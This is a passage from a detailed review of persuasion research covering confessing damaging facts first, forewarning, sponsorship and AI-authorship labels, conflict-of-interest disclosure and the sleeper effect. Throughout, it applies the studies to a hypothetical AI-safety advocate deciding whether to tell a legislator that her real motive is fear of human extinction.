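*Stealing thunder as a courtroom tactic revisited* (Dolnik, Case and Williams, 2003) used further mock trials to test what the tactic depends on. Confessing first helped even when the speaker didn't try to play down the damaging fact, and whether or not opposing counsel also mentioned it. But it stopped helping when opposing counsel told the jurors that the other side had used the tactic on them.

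A lobbyist could easily try this on the legislator by telling him that the advocate mentioned extinction only to make her fraud figures sound more honest. If the courtroom result carries over, her disclosure would lose its advantage over exposure, though it wouldn't necessarily leave her worse off than exposure, since Dolnik and colleagues report only a lost benefit. The lobbyist could make the same accusation against someone who confesses simply to be honest, because the words are the same.

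Some audiences are suspicious even when no opponent has prompted them to be. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that a company's confession worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. Kim and Lee (2021), in *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication*, collected written answers from 286 Koreans, some of whom saw corporate confessions as selfish and irresponsible because they distrusted all corporations. In an experiment with 426 other participants, they found that people still rated a company as more ethical, and were more willing to speak well of it, when it confessed than when it was exposed. However, confession improved the company's credibility only if good follow-up actions accompanied it.

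The advocate might follow up by showing that her disclosed worry doesn't distort her advice, for example by opposing a clause she thinks would do nothing about fraud. *Should I admit my wrongdoings?* (Guchait, Guzzo and colleagues, 2023) found something similar in the workplace. Hospitality managers gave better evaluations to employees who admitted mistakes first, and among those employees, accepting responsibility worked better than blaming others. *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* (Zhou and Shin) compared six pairs of real crises and concluded that confession may not work the same way in Western and non-Western settings.

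#### Attention

How closely people think about the case may matter too, but the findings conflict. Howard, Brewer and Williams (2006), in *How Processing Resources Shape the Influence of Stealing Thunder on Mock-Juror Verdicts*, ran mock trials under conditions that either allowed careful thought or prevented it. According to Struthers and McMinn, they prevented it by playing the recording fast and quietly and by using more complex words. Confession reduced guilty verdicts only among jurors who couldn't think carefully. Those jurors seemed to use the speaker's credibility as a shortcut, accepting his side's arguments because he seemed honest. (Struthers and McMinn at one point report this result the other way round, but the paper's own abstract is clear.)

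According to Kotowski, Ondrus and Williams had found the opposite in 1995, with a larger benefit among people who were not distracted. If Howard and colleagues are right, the advocate's candor would help her most with a legislator who hears her between two votes, and least with an aide who spends a week on the bill. The findings conflict, so it would be unwise to rely on either pattern.

#### Prior reputation

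Fennis and Stroebe ran three experiments on companies. In the first, 65 Dutch students read a news report that a cholesterol drug could cause headaches. They could then order a free CD-ROM with a health check from the drug's maker. Of the 34 students who read that the company had announced the side effect itself, 20 (59%) ordered one, compared with 4 of the 31 (13%) who read that an outside agency had found it.

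The second experiment introduced reputation. Another 71 students read that an existing company had spilled chemical waste into the Rhine, along with older headlines about either its successes or its failures. Either the company or an environmental group announced the spill. Students then rated the company's trustworthiness from 1 to 5:

| Who announced the spill | Poor reputation | Good reputation |
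|---|---|---|
| The company | 2.83 | 2.77 |
| The environmental group | 2.31 | 2.78 |

Confessing raised a company with a poor reputation to the level of a respected one, but it did nothing for the respected one. A third experiment, with 74 students and an insurer that had wrongly rejected its clients' claims, showed the same pattern. Fennis and Stroebe suggest that people don't expect honesty from a company with a bad record, so its confession impresses them more. A good reputation protects a company from the suspicion that it was hiding the problem.

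In the second experiment, the advantage for the company with a poor reputation was about one standard deviation, twice the effect that Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues found. But each group had only about 18 students, and the confidence interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.8. The real effect is probably nearer the bottom of that range, because small studies tend to reach significance only when they overestimate an effect.

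If the pattern is real, candor should help an advocate most with officials who already distrust her movement and matter less for a respected computer scientist. Lee found some evidence against the pattern, however. Confession worked better on people who were strongly attached to the brand, and they presumably already thought well of the company.

#### The chance of being found out

Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues report that Krylova, Longacre and Phillips (2018) studied job applicants with past wrongdoing and found that those who confessed seemed more credible when a third party was unlikely to have found out. Audiences seem to notice that a speaker gives up more by confessing to something nobody would have discovered than by confessing when about to be caught.

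The advocate would therefore get the most credit for disclosing her fear of extinction if it were private, but then she would have the least need to disclose it. With an essay already online, exposure is a greater threat to her, but a legislator who knows about the essay may think she had little choice but to disclose her fear. A legislator who doesn't know how easily he could have found out can still give her credit.

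Kotowski tested a similar idea by varying whether participants knew that someone else could reveal the information. This knowledge did not significantly change how credible or persuasive the speaker seemed, but almost nothing else in the experiment had an effect either.

### Null results and the comparison with silence

Kotowski's review contains one exception to the usual ranking. In a 1996 experiment by Zablocki, a woman working for the researchers flirted with male participants in a waiting room and asked each whether he would go on a date with her. Some learned that she had a sexually transmitted disease, either from her or by seeing her pill bottle. Of the men she told, 70% agreed to a date, compared with 60% of those who learned nothing and 50% of those who saw the bottle.

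Zablocki's exception is weak evidence against the usual ranking. If confession could beat silence in this way, an advocate would have no reason to hide anything, but Struthers and McMinn report that the differences were not statistically significant because the sample was small. A researcher would need about 90 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference between 70% and 50%, and about 350 to detect one between 70% and 60%.

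Other experiments on dating and personal relationships also found little effect from confessing first. Struthers and McMinn describe one by El-Hajje (1993), in which participants watched a video dating advertisement and learned, either from the person in it or from a fact sheet, that the person was a recovering alcoholic. The source made no significant difference. In a 2008 study by Law, participants found a potential sexual partner far less desirable when they knew he had HIV, and again it made no significant difference who told them. Kathrine Williams (2011), in *The Effects of Prior Knowledge and Stealing Thunder on Interpersonal Social Attraction*, ran a face-to-face experiment with 120 people, and the results mostly did not fit her hypotheses. She thought poor execution and unreliable measurement might explain this.

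Law's result is discouraging for an advocate whose listener strongly dislikes her motive, because a stigma can do so much damage that it hardly matters who reveals it. El-Hajje suspected the opposite problem, that being in recovery from alcoholism was not negative enough to have much effect. Confessing first may help most when the information is damaging but does not decide the listener's judgment by itself.

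Kotowski's own experiment with 180 students compared all three outcomes. Each student read a legal, an "interpersonal" and a "relational" scenario and rated how persuasive the speaker was from 1 to 100. The confession had four versions, which varied in whether the speaker also rebutted the damaging information and whether the student knew that someone else could reveal it. The table shows the average across these four versions.

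| Scenario | Nobody revealed it | The speaker confessed | Someone else revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 47.8 | 44.7 | 46.4 |
| Interpersonal | 66.7 | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| Relational | 58.9 | 57.9 | 50.3 |

None of the differences between confession and exposure was significant. In the interpersonal scenario, though, all the confessing speakers were significantly less persuasive, by more than 20 points, than speakers about whom nobody revealed anything. Adding a rebuttal didn't help, and in the relational scenario it made confessing speakers significantly less persuasive.

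In all three scenarios, speakers who confessed averaged slightly higher credibility ratings than speakers who were exposed, although nearly all of these differences could be due to chance. People may think a speaker is more honest for confessing and still be less inclined to agree with her.

This experiment is limited evidence for two reasons. The questionnaire was 25 pages long, and students complained about it. In the legal scenario, even exposure did the speaker no measurable harm, so there was no such harm for confessing first to reduce. Still, the experiment does not support the idea that stealing thunder works reliably everywhere.

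There appears to be no meta-analysis of the whole field. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues pooled only their own experiments, as did Nguyen and colleagues. Kotowski's and Kathrine Williams's weak results are in master's theses, while the best-known successes are in journals, a pattern that publication bias would produce. The pooled analysis by Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues is less open to this objection because it includes previously unpublished experiments with weaker results. Their standardized difference of about 0.5 is probably the best available estimate for public figures, but it comes from one research group and from students reading short invented stories.

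#### Products with declared flaws

A recent experiment on food ordering compares disclosure with silence more directly, but has no exposure condition. Meng, Ji and Sun (2026), in *From Product Disclosure to Brand Trust*, showed 196 Chinese consumers the ordering page of an invented fast-food brand. One group saw a page for French fries with a red banner warning of high salt and calories. A second group saw the fries with a green banner describing them as premium and crispy. A third saw only the picture and the ingredients, and a fourth saw no page for fries. Everyone then rated the brand's chicken salad.

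Trust in the salad averaged 5.95 on a 7-point scale after the warning and 5.61 after the praise, a significant difference. But it averaged 5.96 after the plain page, so most of the warning's advantage over the praise may have come from not boasting. Compared with the plain page, the warning did improve one judgment, how reliable and honest people thought the brand was. It had no significant effect on whether they intended to buy the salad.

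The plain page is like an advocate who describes what a bill would do without saying why she cares. In this experiment, it did no worse than the page that confessed the flaw, at least while nobody exposed the flaw. A second experiment by Meng and colleagues is more worrying for advocates who want to be candid about extinction. Declaring a flaw built less trust in the brand when people did not expect that flaw in that kind of product. People expect fries to be salty, but a legislator expecting a conversation about fraud may be very surprised to hear about human extinction.

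### Explanations for the effect

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the benefit of confessing first. Each gives a different reason to expect the same benefit from confessing a motive.

The oldest explanation is that confessing makes speakers more credible, because people believe those who act against their own interest. Williams and colleagues' path analysis supports this, as does Howard and colleagues' finding that jurors used credibility as a shortcut. In Fennis and Stroebe's third experiment, ratings of trustworthiness statistically accounted for the effect of confession on people's opinion of the company. However, some of the trustworthiness questions concerned expertise and innovation, so the result doesn't isolate honesty. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues measured trustworthiness and expertise separately. In their pooled data, a plain confession improved both, but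 explaining the confession improved only trustworthiness.

Dolnik and colleagues found evidence against this explanation. If jurors are more lenient because they find the speaker credible, the effect of confession on their judgments should shrink once researchers control for credibility. According to Kotowski, it did not shrink significantly. He replies that the researchers may have measured credibility poorly, and that confession could also work in another way.

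Dolnik and colleagues propose that this second route is a *change of meaning*. Mock jurors who heard a confession reinterpreted the damaging evidence as less serious. The psychologist Kipling Williams, who worked on both the 1993 and the 2003 trial experiments, told Purdue News that jurors take an attorney's readiness to mention damaging evidence as a sign that it can't be very serious. Fennis and Stroebe describe the reverse inference, in which people assume a company would hide a fact only if it were very damaging.

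The evidence for a change of meaning is mixed. Lee found that confession didn't affect how severe people thought a company's crisis was, and in Kotowski's experiment it didn't significantly change how negative people found the information.

The third explanation, lost scarcity, draws on *commodity theory*, which the psychologist Timothy Brock proposed in 1968. The theory holds that people value information more when it is hard to get, so a secret seems more important when a journalist uncovers it than when a politician volunteers it. Nguyen and colleagues argue that vague confessions do so little because the details remain restricted and people still want them. The theory has more trouble explaining why it helps to say why one confessed, since this reveals no further facts about the offense. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues suggest that giving a reason makes the whole affair seem less secretive,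 but stretching the theory this far makes it hard to test.

Experiments on news coverage partly support the lost scarcity explanation. Struthers and McMinn describe three studies by Ondrus (1998). In one, working journalists read about a political candidate who owed $300,000 in child support, and found the story less interesting when he had revealed the debt himself. But when Ondrus asked participants to write the story, those who believed the politician had come forward wrote longer articles. She thought the reason might be the novelty of a politician volunteering bad news.

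The credibility explanation is the most encouraging for the advocate because it applies whether she confesses to a crime or a belief. If the legislator sees that she has told him something that could hurt her, he has a reason to trust her on fraud. A change of meaning would help her more, since he might decide that a worry she can mention so calmly is less outlandish than he had supposed. That seems less likely, because someone who finds extinction absurd may still find it absurd however she raises it. Lost scarcity requires only that she has already told the legislator enough for the old essay in the lobbyist's email to hold no surprises. With reporters, the same openness could backfire if the confession itself became the story, as in Ondrus's writing experiment.

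## Experiments on announcing persuasive intent and conflicts of interest

Besides the harm from exposure, an advocate needs to know how much less persuasive she would be if she disclosed a motive that nobody would otherwise discover. Researchers have studied this by warning people that a message is meant to persuade them, labeling advertisements and AI-written text, and having advisers admit that they profit from their own advice. The comparison group in these experiments usually hears nothing about the motive, and nobody catches the speaker hiding it.

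### Warnings before a message

*Forewarning* means telling people, before they receive a message, that someone wants to persuade them or what the message will argue. In *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, Wood and Quinn (2003) pooled experiments on forewarning in two meta-analyses. One covered 25 studies that measured opinions after the warning but before the message, and the other covered 23 that measured them after the message. In the main analyses, the message always argued against what participants already believed, and participants expected it within 15 minutes of the warning. A positive *d* in the table means opinions moved toward the message's position.

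| When researchers measured opinions | Comparison group | Studies | Average *d* | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the warning, before the message | No warning | 20 | 0.37 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| After the message | Same message, no warning | 17 | −0.38 | −0.48 to −0.28 |
| After the message | No warning and no message | 7 | 0.21 | 0.06 to 0.37 |

After receiving the message, warned participants agreed with it less than unwarned participants did. The effect size was 0.38, a little below medium, and 16 of the 17 studies found an effect in the same direction. Benoit's earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies found a correlation of .18, which is an effect of about the same size.

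Warned participants still seem to have ended up closer to the message's position than people who never received the message, so the warning weakened its effect without eliminating it. This finding is less certain because the interval widened to between −0.15 and 0.61, which includes zero, when Wood and Quinn allowed the true effect to vary from study to study.

Oddly, the same warning increased agreement before the message arrived. Wood and Quinn think people who expect to lose an argument move toward the other side early so that they won't feel gullible later. Early agreement was strong when participants expected to hear from an expert (d = 0.71) and absent when they expected to hear from someone like themselves (d = −0.04). It also disappeared when the experimenters canceled the message. Quinn and Wood (2004), in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals*, add that a warning can make people more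 susceptible if it makes them worry about being gullible. A lobbyist who told the legislator that the advocate "talks everyone round" might therefore get him to soften before the meeting, but this would help her little, because the effect doesn't seem to outlast the message.

#### How much the topic matters to the listener

Six experiments varied how much the topic affected participants. In some, researchers told one group of college students that an unwelcome university policy would start immediately and another group that it was years away. Warnings produced strong resistance when the topic affected participants more (d = −0.92) and almost none when it affected them less (d = −0.01).

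The larger figure depends heavily on two experiments by Chen and colleagues, which found effects of −2.31 and −2.70 with only 10 and 20 people per group. Without them, the average for involving topics would be about −0.6. In the studies that didn't vary involvement, the difference between involving topics (−0.37) and less involving ones (−0.23) was small and nonsignificant. Involvement probably increases resistance, but by less than the headline comparison suggests.

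A legislator with an AI company in his district has more at stake than one without, so he would probably resist more if the advocate announced her goal. However, these experiments used messages that participants disagreed with. A legislator who already wants to act on fraud has no reason to resist a fraud bill, though he may well argue with the advocate about extinction.

#### What a legislator already knows

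A legislator who agrees to meet an advocate already knows that the advocate will try to persuade them, unlike many of the unwarned participants in these experiments. Resistance was about the same whether the warning mentioned only an intention to persuade (d = −0.45), only the topic and position (−0.42), or all three (−0.39). If the same is true of legislators, a calendar entry that reads "AI testing bill" already produces most of the resistance that a forewarning would, whether or not the advocate mentions extinction.

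The meta-analysis therefore probably overstates how much less persuasive she would be if she disclosed her motive in a meeting. It may better predict the reaction of a newspaper reader who assumes an article is neutral reporting until reading a note at the top that its author campaigns for AI regulation. The meta-analysis measures agreement with a message, so it doesn't show whether people trusted the speaker less.

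### Counterarguing and reactance

*Counterarguing* means thinking of arguments against a message. Warned listeners can start before the speaker does, by reviewing the reasons for their own view and looking for weak points in the arguments they expect, so that they have replies ready.

Several results fit this explanation. Resistance was greater when people wrote down their thoughts between the warning and the message (d = −0.64), although the comparison with other studies fell just short of significance. When people did an unrelated task instead, the warning had no significant effect. In three experiments on topics that mattered to participants, a wait of 2 to 10 minutes after the warning increased resistance by a further 0.34. An advocate who emails a legislator about extinction a week before their meeting gives him and his staff much more time to prepare objections than one who first raises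 it at the meeting.

That may be a good reason to email him. If the objections are sound, he should hear them, and an advocate who raises extinction with him only when he has no time to think about it isn't being very candid.

Albarracín and Karan (2022), in *Resistance to Persuasion*, distinguish counterarguing from *source derogation*, in which people protect their opinion by attacking the person who challenges it. A legislator can think of five objections to a bill and still regard the advocate as honest, but if he protects his view by deciding that she is a crank, he trusts her less. Most forewarning experiments recorded only opinions, so their results don't show which response occurred.

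*Reactance* is a different kind of resistance. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that when people feel that someone is threatening their freedom to think or act as they like, they try to restore it, for example by doing the opposite of what the speaker wants. If reactance explained the effect of warnings, "I am here to change your mind" should provoke more resistance than a neutral description of the topic, but the figures for the different kinds of warning were similar. Wood and Quinn don't rule reactance out, since few of the original researchers measured it.

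There is better evidence that bossy language causes reactance. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) pooled 33 studies and found that language threatening people's freedom increased reactance (r = .20, or a *d* of about 0.4). Angrier people were less persuaded (r = −.23), though people may also get angry because they already dislike what a message recommends. Whether a message described gains or losses made no significant difference to reactance, so an advocate can probably mention a terrible outcome such as extinction without provoking it, as long as she doesn't tell the legislator that he has no choice.

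### Sponsorship labels

Advertisers often pay for content that looks like ordinary journalism or entertainment, such as a blogger's praise for a free pair of shoes. A sponsorship label reveals the arrangement. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Disclosing Sponsored Content* (Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues, 2020) pooled 61 papers that compared such content with and without a label. The table converts its correlations to *d*, assuming groups of equal size.

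| Effect of the label on | Correlation r | Approximate *d* |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing the content as advertising | .255 | 0.53 |
| Understanding the intention to persuade | .257 | 0.53 |
| Resistance, such as skepticism | .110 | 0.22 |
| Credibility of the source or message | −.132 | −0.27 |
| Attitude toward the brand | −.108 | −0.22 |
| Intention to buy or otherwise act | −.023 (not significant) | −0.05 |

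People learned something about the content from the labels, and the advertiser lost a little credibility and goodwill. The labels had no detectable effect on what people intended to do. The equivalent for an advocate would be a legislator who thinks slightly less of her after she discloses her motive but is about as likely to vote for the bill as before.

*Informing consumers about 'hidden' advertising* (Boerman and Van Reijmersdal, 2016) reviews 21 studies and reports that many people never notice these labels. The average effect across everyone shown a label therefore understates the effect on those who noticed it. A legislator can hardly miss an advocate telling him in person that she fears human extinction, so her disclosure could reduce persuasion more than a small "#spon" at the end of a post does.

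In a path analysis, Eisend and colleagues found that recognizing an advertisement helped people remember the brand but had almost no overall effect on their attitude toward it. Attitudes were less favorable when people understood that someone was trying to influence them. These are correlations, so understanding the intent may not have caused the less favorable attitudes.

People seem to object to particular motives more than to disclosure itself. In *Effects of different sponsorship disclosure message types* (2020), people found a product review just as acceptable when the reviewer disclosed getting the product for free as when the reviewer disclosed nothing. They trusted the reviewer less if the disclosure mentioned payment or a sales commission. The advocate earns no commission if the bill passes, which should help her, but a legislator could find a fear of extinction more off-putting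 than an ordinary financial interest.

*Investigating the effects of sponsorship and forewarning disclosures on recipients' reactance* (2020) found that adding a message meant to activate people's knowledge of persuasion strengthened a sponsorship label's effect on distrust, and that distrust increased reactance. An advocate might therefore provoke less distrust and reactance with one clear sentence about extinction than with the same sentence followed by an explanation of how advocates choose their arguments.

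Labels that plainly used the word "advertising" had almost no effect on credibility (r = .01), while other labels lowered it (r = −.15). Only six estimates came from labels with that word, but the result fits the finding that specific admissions protect a speaker better than vague ones.

### Labels on messages written by AI

Lawmakers have proposed similar labels for AI-generated text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested such labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a message in favor of each of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Each participant read one message and rated their support for its policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human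 policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval: −1.73 to 1.96), so it probably removed less than a fifth of the message's effect, if it removed any. About 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, so disbelief doesn't explain why the difference was so small.

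Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance. Among participants who believed the label they saw, the gap was 1.82 points and narrowly missed statistical significance. Older participants did respond worse to the AI label than to the human one.

*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes several studies in which people responded less favorably to messages they attributed to AI. In one, people disliked vaccine messages more when the label attributed them to AI instead of to human authorities. In another, people judged arguments less persuasive if they thought AI had written them. These results may be compatible with the null result from Gallegos and colleagues, who measured how much people changed their minds, because people can call a message unpersuasive and still change their minds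 after reading it.

Their experiment offers limited encouragement for candor. They deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and readers could assess the evidence in the messages without caring who wrote them. The label also identified an author but did not reveal a motive. (Admitting to using AI for one's own work is a different situation, and colleagues may trust a person less for it.) If the advocate's fraud figures are good, the experiment gives some reason to hope that they will persuade a legislator who finds their source odd.

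### Disclosed conflicts of interest

Disclosure may do harm even when the audience hears and understands it, because an adviser who discloses her interests can still change her advice, whereas a label on a finished message doesn't change the message.

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested disclosure by having people guess the value of a jar of coins with an adviser's help. Guessers were paid according to their accuracy, as *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) explains, but some advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the guesser guessed high. The researchers disclosed this conflict to only some of the guessers.

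Guessers generally did not discount biased advice enough, even when they knew about the bias. Disclosure also made the advice worse, and Cain and colleagues give two reasons. In *strategic exaggeration*, advisers inflate their advice because they expect the listener to discount it. In *moral licensing*, advisers feel freer to exaggerate because they have given fair warning.

An invented example shows how a more skeptical listener can end up worse off. Suppose a man is guessing how much money is in a jar that holds $20. Without disclosure, his adviser suggests $24, and he subtracts $2 and guesses $22. With disclosure, she suggests $28, and he subtracts $4 and guesses $24. He is right to trust her less, but his error doubles from $2 to $4 because she raised her suggestion by more than he increased his discount.

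The advocate could do something similar without quite intending to. Having admitted that she fears extinction, she may feel entitled to choose the highest available estimate of fraud losses, since the legislator knows her motive. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011), in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, investigated both mechanisms further and found that people corrected for biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. To make her disclosure useful, the advocate could refer the legislator to a fraud researcher who doesn't share her worries about extinction.

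The coin-jar result may not apply directly to the advocate. An adviser in the experiment gained from the guesser's mistakes, while the advocate believes she is helping the legislator. She also has to work with him again, so he could later punish her for a bad figure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that laboratory experiments on disclosure have had conflicting results, and that in some, feedback, sanctions and norms reduced its harmful effects. They aren't convinced by the more favorable experiments, which they say often make it unrealistically obvious that the adviser is lying on purpose.

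Evidence from medicine is mixed too. According to *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, a Massachusetts disclosure law reduced prescriptions for branded and generic antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins. A 2012 federal law on payments from drug companies to doctors had little effect on the average payment but led companies to pay more money to fewer doctors.

Disclosure can also put pressure on the listener. Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found that people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest could trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it. Refusing might look like accusing the adviser of corruption, and some people also felt they ought to help her get what she wanted. The pressure was weaker when someone other than the adviser disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later.

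A legislator may feel this pressure if an advocate tells him in person that she lies awake worrying about extinction. Refusing her would be awkward, and he might promise support that he later regrets. His trust in her would fall while his compliance rose, so a researcher who counted only promises would wrongly conclude that candor had made him trust her. The advocate could reduce the pressure by telling him not to answer until she has left.

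### Discrediting information that arrives after the message

The timing of a disclosure could matter on its own. In Eisend and colleagues' data, labels that appeared after the sponsored content were associated with a large loss of credibility (r = −.42, or a *d* of about −0.9), while labels that appeared before or during it were associated with almost none (r = −.01). Attitudes toward the brand showed the same pattern, with correlations of −.35 for late labels and −.05 for the others.

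This is some of the best evidence on late disclosure, though it comes from advertising. It points to resentment at having been given a false impression more than to resistance during the message, because a late label can't help anyone resist. However, only 15 of the 82 credibility estimates involved late labels, and the comparison is between different studies, which may also have differed in other ways, such as how deceptive the content seemed.

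The damage from late information may not last. During the Second World War, Carl Hovland and his colleagues showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The difference in opinion between soldiers who had seen it and soldiers who hadn't was larger after nine weeks than after five days. This *sleeper effect* is a delayed increase in the influence of a message that people at first discounted, for instance because they distrusted its source. Over time, the reason for discounting the message influences people less, but the arguments still influence them.

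*In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) called the sleeper effect notoriously hard to produce or replicate. Kumkale and Albarracín later pooled 72 data sets in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (2004) and found that messages with a discrediting cue regained only a little influence on average (*d* of about 0.08 or 0.09, with a confidence interval starting just above zero). The increase was larger when the arguments were persuasive in themselves and the discrediting information initially had a strong effect. It was also larger when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when the discrediting information came after it.

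The order matters because people who already distrust a source may ignore or dispute its arguments as they arrive, which leaves little persuasive effect to recover later. People who learn of the problem afterward have already absorbed the arguments. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) suggests that they store the information about the source separately from their understanding of what happened. They can combine the two for a while, but the link weakens. Warnings about fake news may wear off similarly. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) found that they helped only briefly.

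Suppose the lobbyist sends the legislator the advocate's old essay the day after she meets with him, and the legislator's support for the bill drops. Three months later, the legislator may remember her fraud figures better than the essay and drift back toward supporting the bill. If the lobbyist had sent the essay before the meeting, the legislator might have spent the meeting thinking of objections, and he would have had less support to regain. Late exposure could therefore do less lasting damage to agreement than a same-day test would suggest. It could even do less than disclosure at the start, which gives the legislator a reason to discount her arguments as he hears them.

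An advocate shouldn't count on this recovery, because on average it is tiny compared with the immediate loss associated with late sponsorship labels. The vote might also take place the following week, and the lobbyist can send the essay again.

The sleeper effect changes people's opinion of the topic, but they may still distrust the source as much as before. In Hovland's later experiments, participants could still remember which sources were untrustworthy when those sources' influence recovered. He therefore gave up the idea that people simply forget the source, and proposed that they stop connecting it with the message.

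Distrust might fade too if people forgot the reason for it. In several of the experiments Kumkale and Albarracín reviewed, fewer than one participant in ten could recall the discrediting information at the later test. But those participants had read short texts by people they would never meet. A legislator who sees the advocate at the next hearing has a reminder of the essay. He might keep quoting her fraud figures without remembering where he heard them, and still refuse to meet her again.

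## Experiments comparing stated motives with exposed ones

In experiments on warnings and labels, people learn about a speaker's motive, but the speaker has rarely given them a different one. An exposed advocate is in a worse position, because the legislator can compare the reason she gave him with the one she left out. Some researchers have studied this mismatch by giving people grounds to doubt a company's or campaign group's stated motive. Others have compared people who admit using AI with people who are caught using it. The experiments on motives rarely include exposure by a third party, and those on AI use concern conduct instead of motives, so an advocate has to draw on both to predict how exposure of her motive would affect her.

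### Companies that profit from good works

In *When Is Honesty the Best Policy?* (2003), Mark Forehand and Sonya Grier asked why consumers distrust companies that do good works. Consumers might dislike that the company profits, in which case it should keep quiet about the profit. Or they might dislike that the company hides the profit, in which case admitting it should help.

According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, 160 students at a university on the US West Coast read about unnamed companies that sold baby food, software, athletic clothing and health insurance. The software company, for example, offered to pay employees for time spent tutoring people who lacked computer skills. In one version the company said only that it wanted to ease a social problem, while in another it admitted that it also hoped to expand the market for its products. The researchers separately varied how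 obvious the benefit to the company was. Students said why they thought the company had started the program and rated the company on 7-point scales for qualities such as trustworthiness and sincerity.

Students rated the company lowest when it obviously benefited but claimed only public-spirited aims. When it admitted an obvious benefit, its ratings did not seem to suffer. Students could see the same benefit in both cases, so the lower ratings came from the mismatch between the company's stated motives and its visible ones. Forehand and Grier attribute the reaction to "the perception that the firm is being deceptive about the benefits it receives."

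The result reversed among students who hadn't noticed on their own that the company benefited. They thought less of a company that disclosed its profit motive than of one that didn't. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* adds that the skeptics were mainly people who had thought about the profit motive first and then heard the company mention only altruistic goals. Skepticism also lowered ratings the most when students had to explain the company's behavior before rating it.

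For an advocate, a lot depends on what the legislator knows before she arrives. Suppose her organization's home page is about human extinction and his aide has printed it out for him. If she talks only about fraud, she is in the same position as the software company that didn't mention its sales. If he has instead never heard of her organization, raising extinction gives him a reason for doubt that he didn't have.

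The advocate also has to consider what the legislator may learn later, because a lobbyist's email can reveal her motive the day after the meeting. Forehand and Grier didn't test this, since their students had all the information about the company before they judged it. Their experiment supports candor with a suspicious audience, and silence with an unsuspecting one as long as it stays unsuspecting.

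### Environmental groups that argue from economics

The advocate's hidden motive, unlike the companies', is not selfish, so a campaign group makes a better comparison. Psychologists at Leiden University in the Netherlands have studied both kinds of organization side by side, on the subject of carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from power plants and factories and stores it underground.

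In *Origins and consequences of public trust*, Terwel (2009) first surveyed 264 Dutch people about real organizations involved in the technology. On a 7-point scale, trust averaged 5.02 for environmental groups and 4.27 for industrial companies. Respondents rated the two about equally competent (4.67 and 4.65), but believed that the environmental groups acted mainly for the public and the companies mainly for themselves. Once Terwel controlled for these beliefs, the type of organization no longer predicted trust. However, people may credit an organization with good motives because they already trust it, and the survey can't rule this out.

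In the next experiment, 78 students each read that either environmental groups or industrial companies had written a report in favor of carbon storage. They then read an extract that argued either that the technology would reduce acidification, which is good for the environment, or that it would help Dutch exports. Students in a pilot study had found the two arguments about equally credible.

An environmental group that talks about exports is doing roughly what an AI safety group does when it talks about fraud. Its argument may well be true, but the audience has reason to think the group cares more about something else.

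Trust averaged 4.12 when the argument matched the motive that students expected and 3.55 when it didn't. This is a *d* of about 0.45, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap in perceived honesty was larger and significant, at 4.13 against 3.45 (*d* of about 0.56), and it statistically accounted for the gap in trust. A conference paper on the same experiment, by Terwel, Harinck and colleagues (2009), in *Just say what they expect you to say*, used a slightly longer honesty scale and gives the ratings for each kind of organization:

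| Perceived honesty (1 to 7) | Environmental argument | Economic argument |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental groups | 4.64 | 3.75 |
| Industrial companies | 3.03 | 3.58 |

An unexpected argument lowered the environmental groups' scores by 0.89 points, a statistically significant drop, and the companies' scores by 0.55, which was not significant. With about 20 students in each condition, the two drops are too similar to tell apart, so the experiment doesn't show that people hold public-interest groups to a stricter standard.

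Students thought environmental groups much more honest than companies when each gave the reason students expected of it. When both gave economic arguments, this advantage nearly disappeared. A campaigner for a public-interest group may therefore have more to lose than a lobbyist, because people expect better of her.

These results seem to conflict with the older finding that speakers gain credibility by defying expectations, like the lawyer who spoke against his own environmental past. Terwel and colleagues note a similar conflict with a theory of stereotypes, which implies that companies should have benefited from sounding unexpectedly concerned about the environment. The conflict may be only apparent, because the lawyer took a surprising position and in some versions risked offending his audience, while the organizations in Leiden all took the same position and varied only the reason. A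 reason that someone can give without sacrificing anything can look like salesmanship. On this reading, the advocate might gain credit for surprise by talking about extinction, but not by talking about fraud.

Just before showing students the argument, the experimenters had also asked them what they thought motivated the organizations. If Forehand and Grier are right about people who think about causes first, that question probably made the mismatch more damaging than it would be for someone skimming a newspaper.

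#### Giving both reasons

Terwel then tested a compromise on 51 more students, this time using only industrial companies. The report contained two environmental arguments, two economic arguments, or one of each.

| Arguments that the companies gave | Trust | Perceived honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Two environmental | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Two economic | 3.84 | 4.29 |
| One of each | 4.10 | 4.00 |

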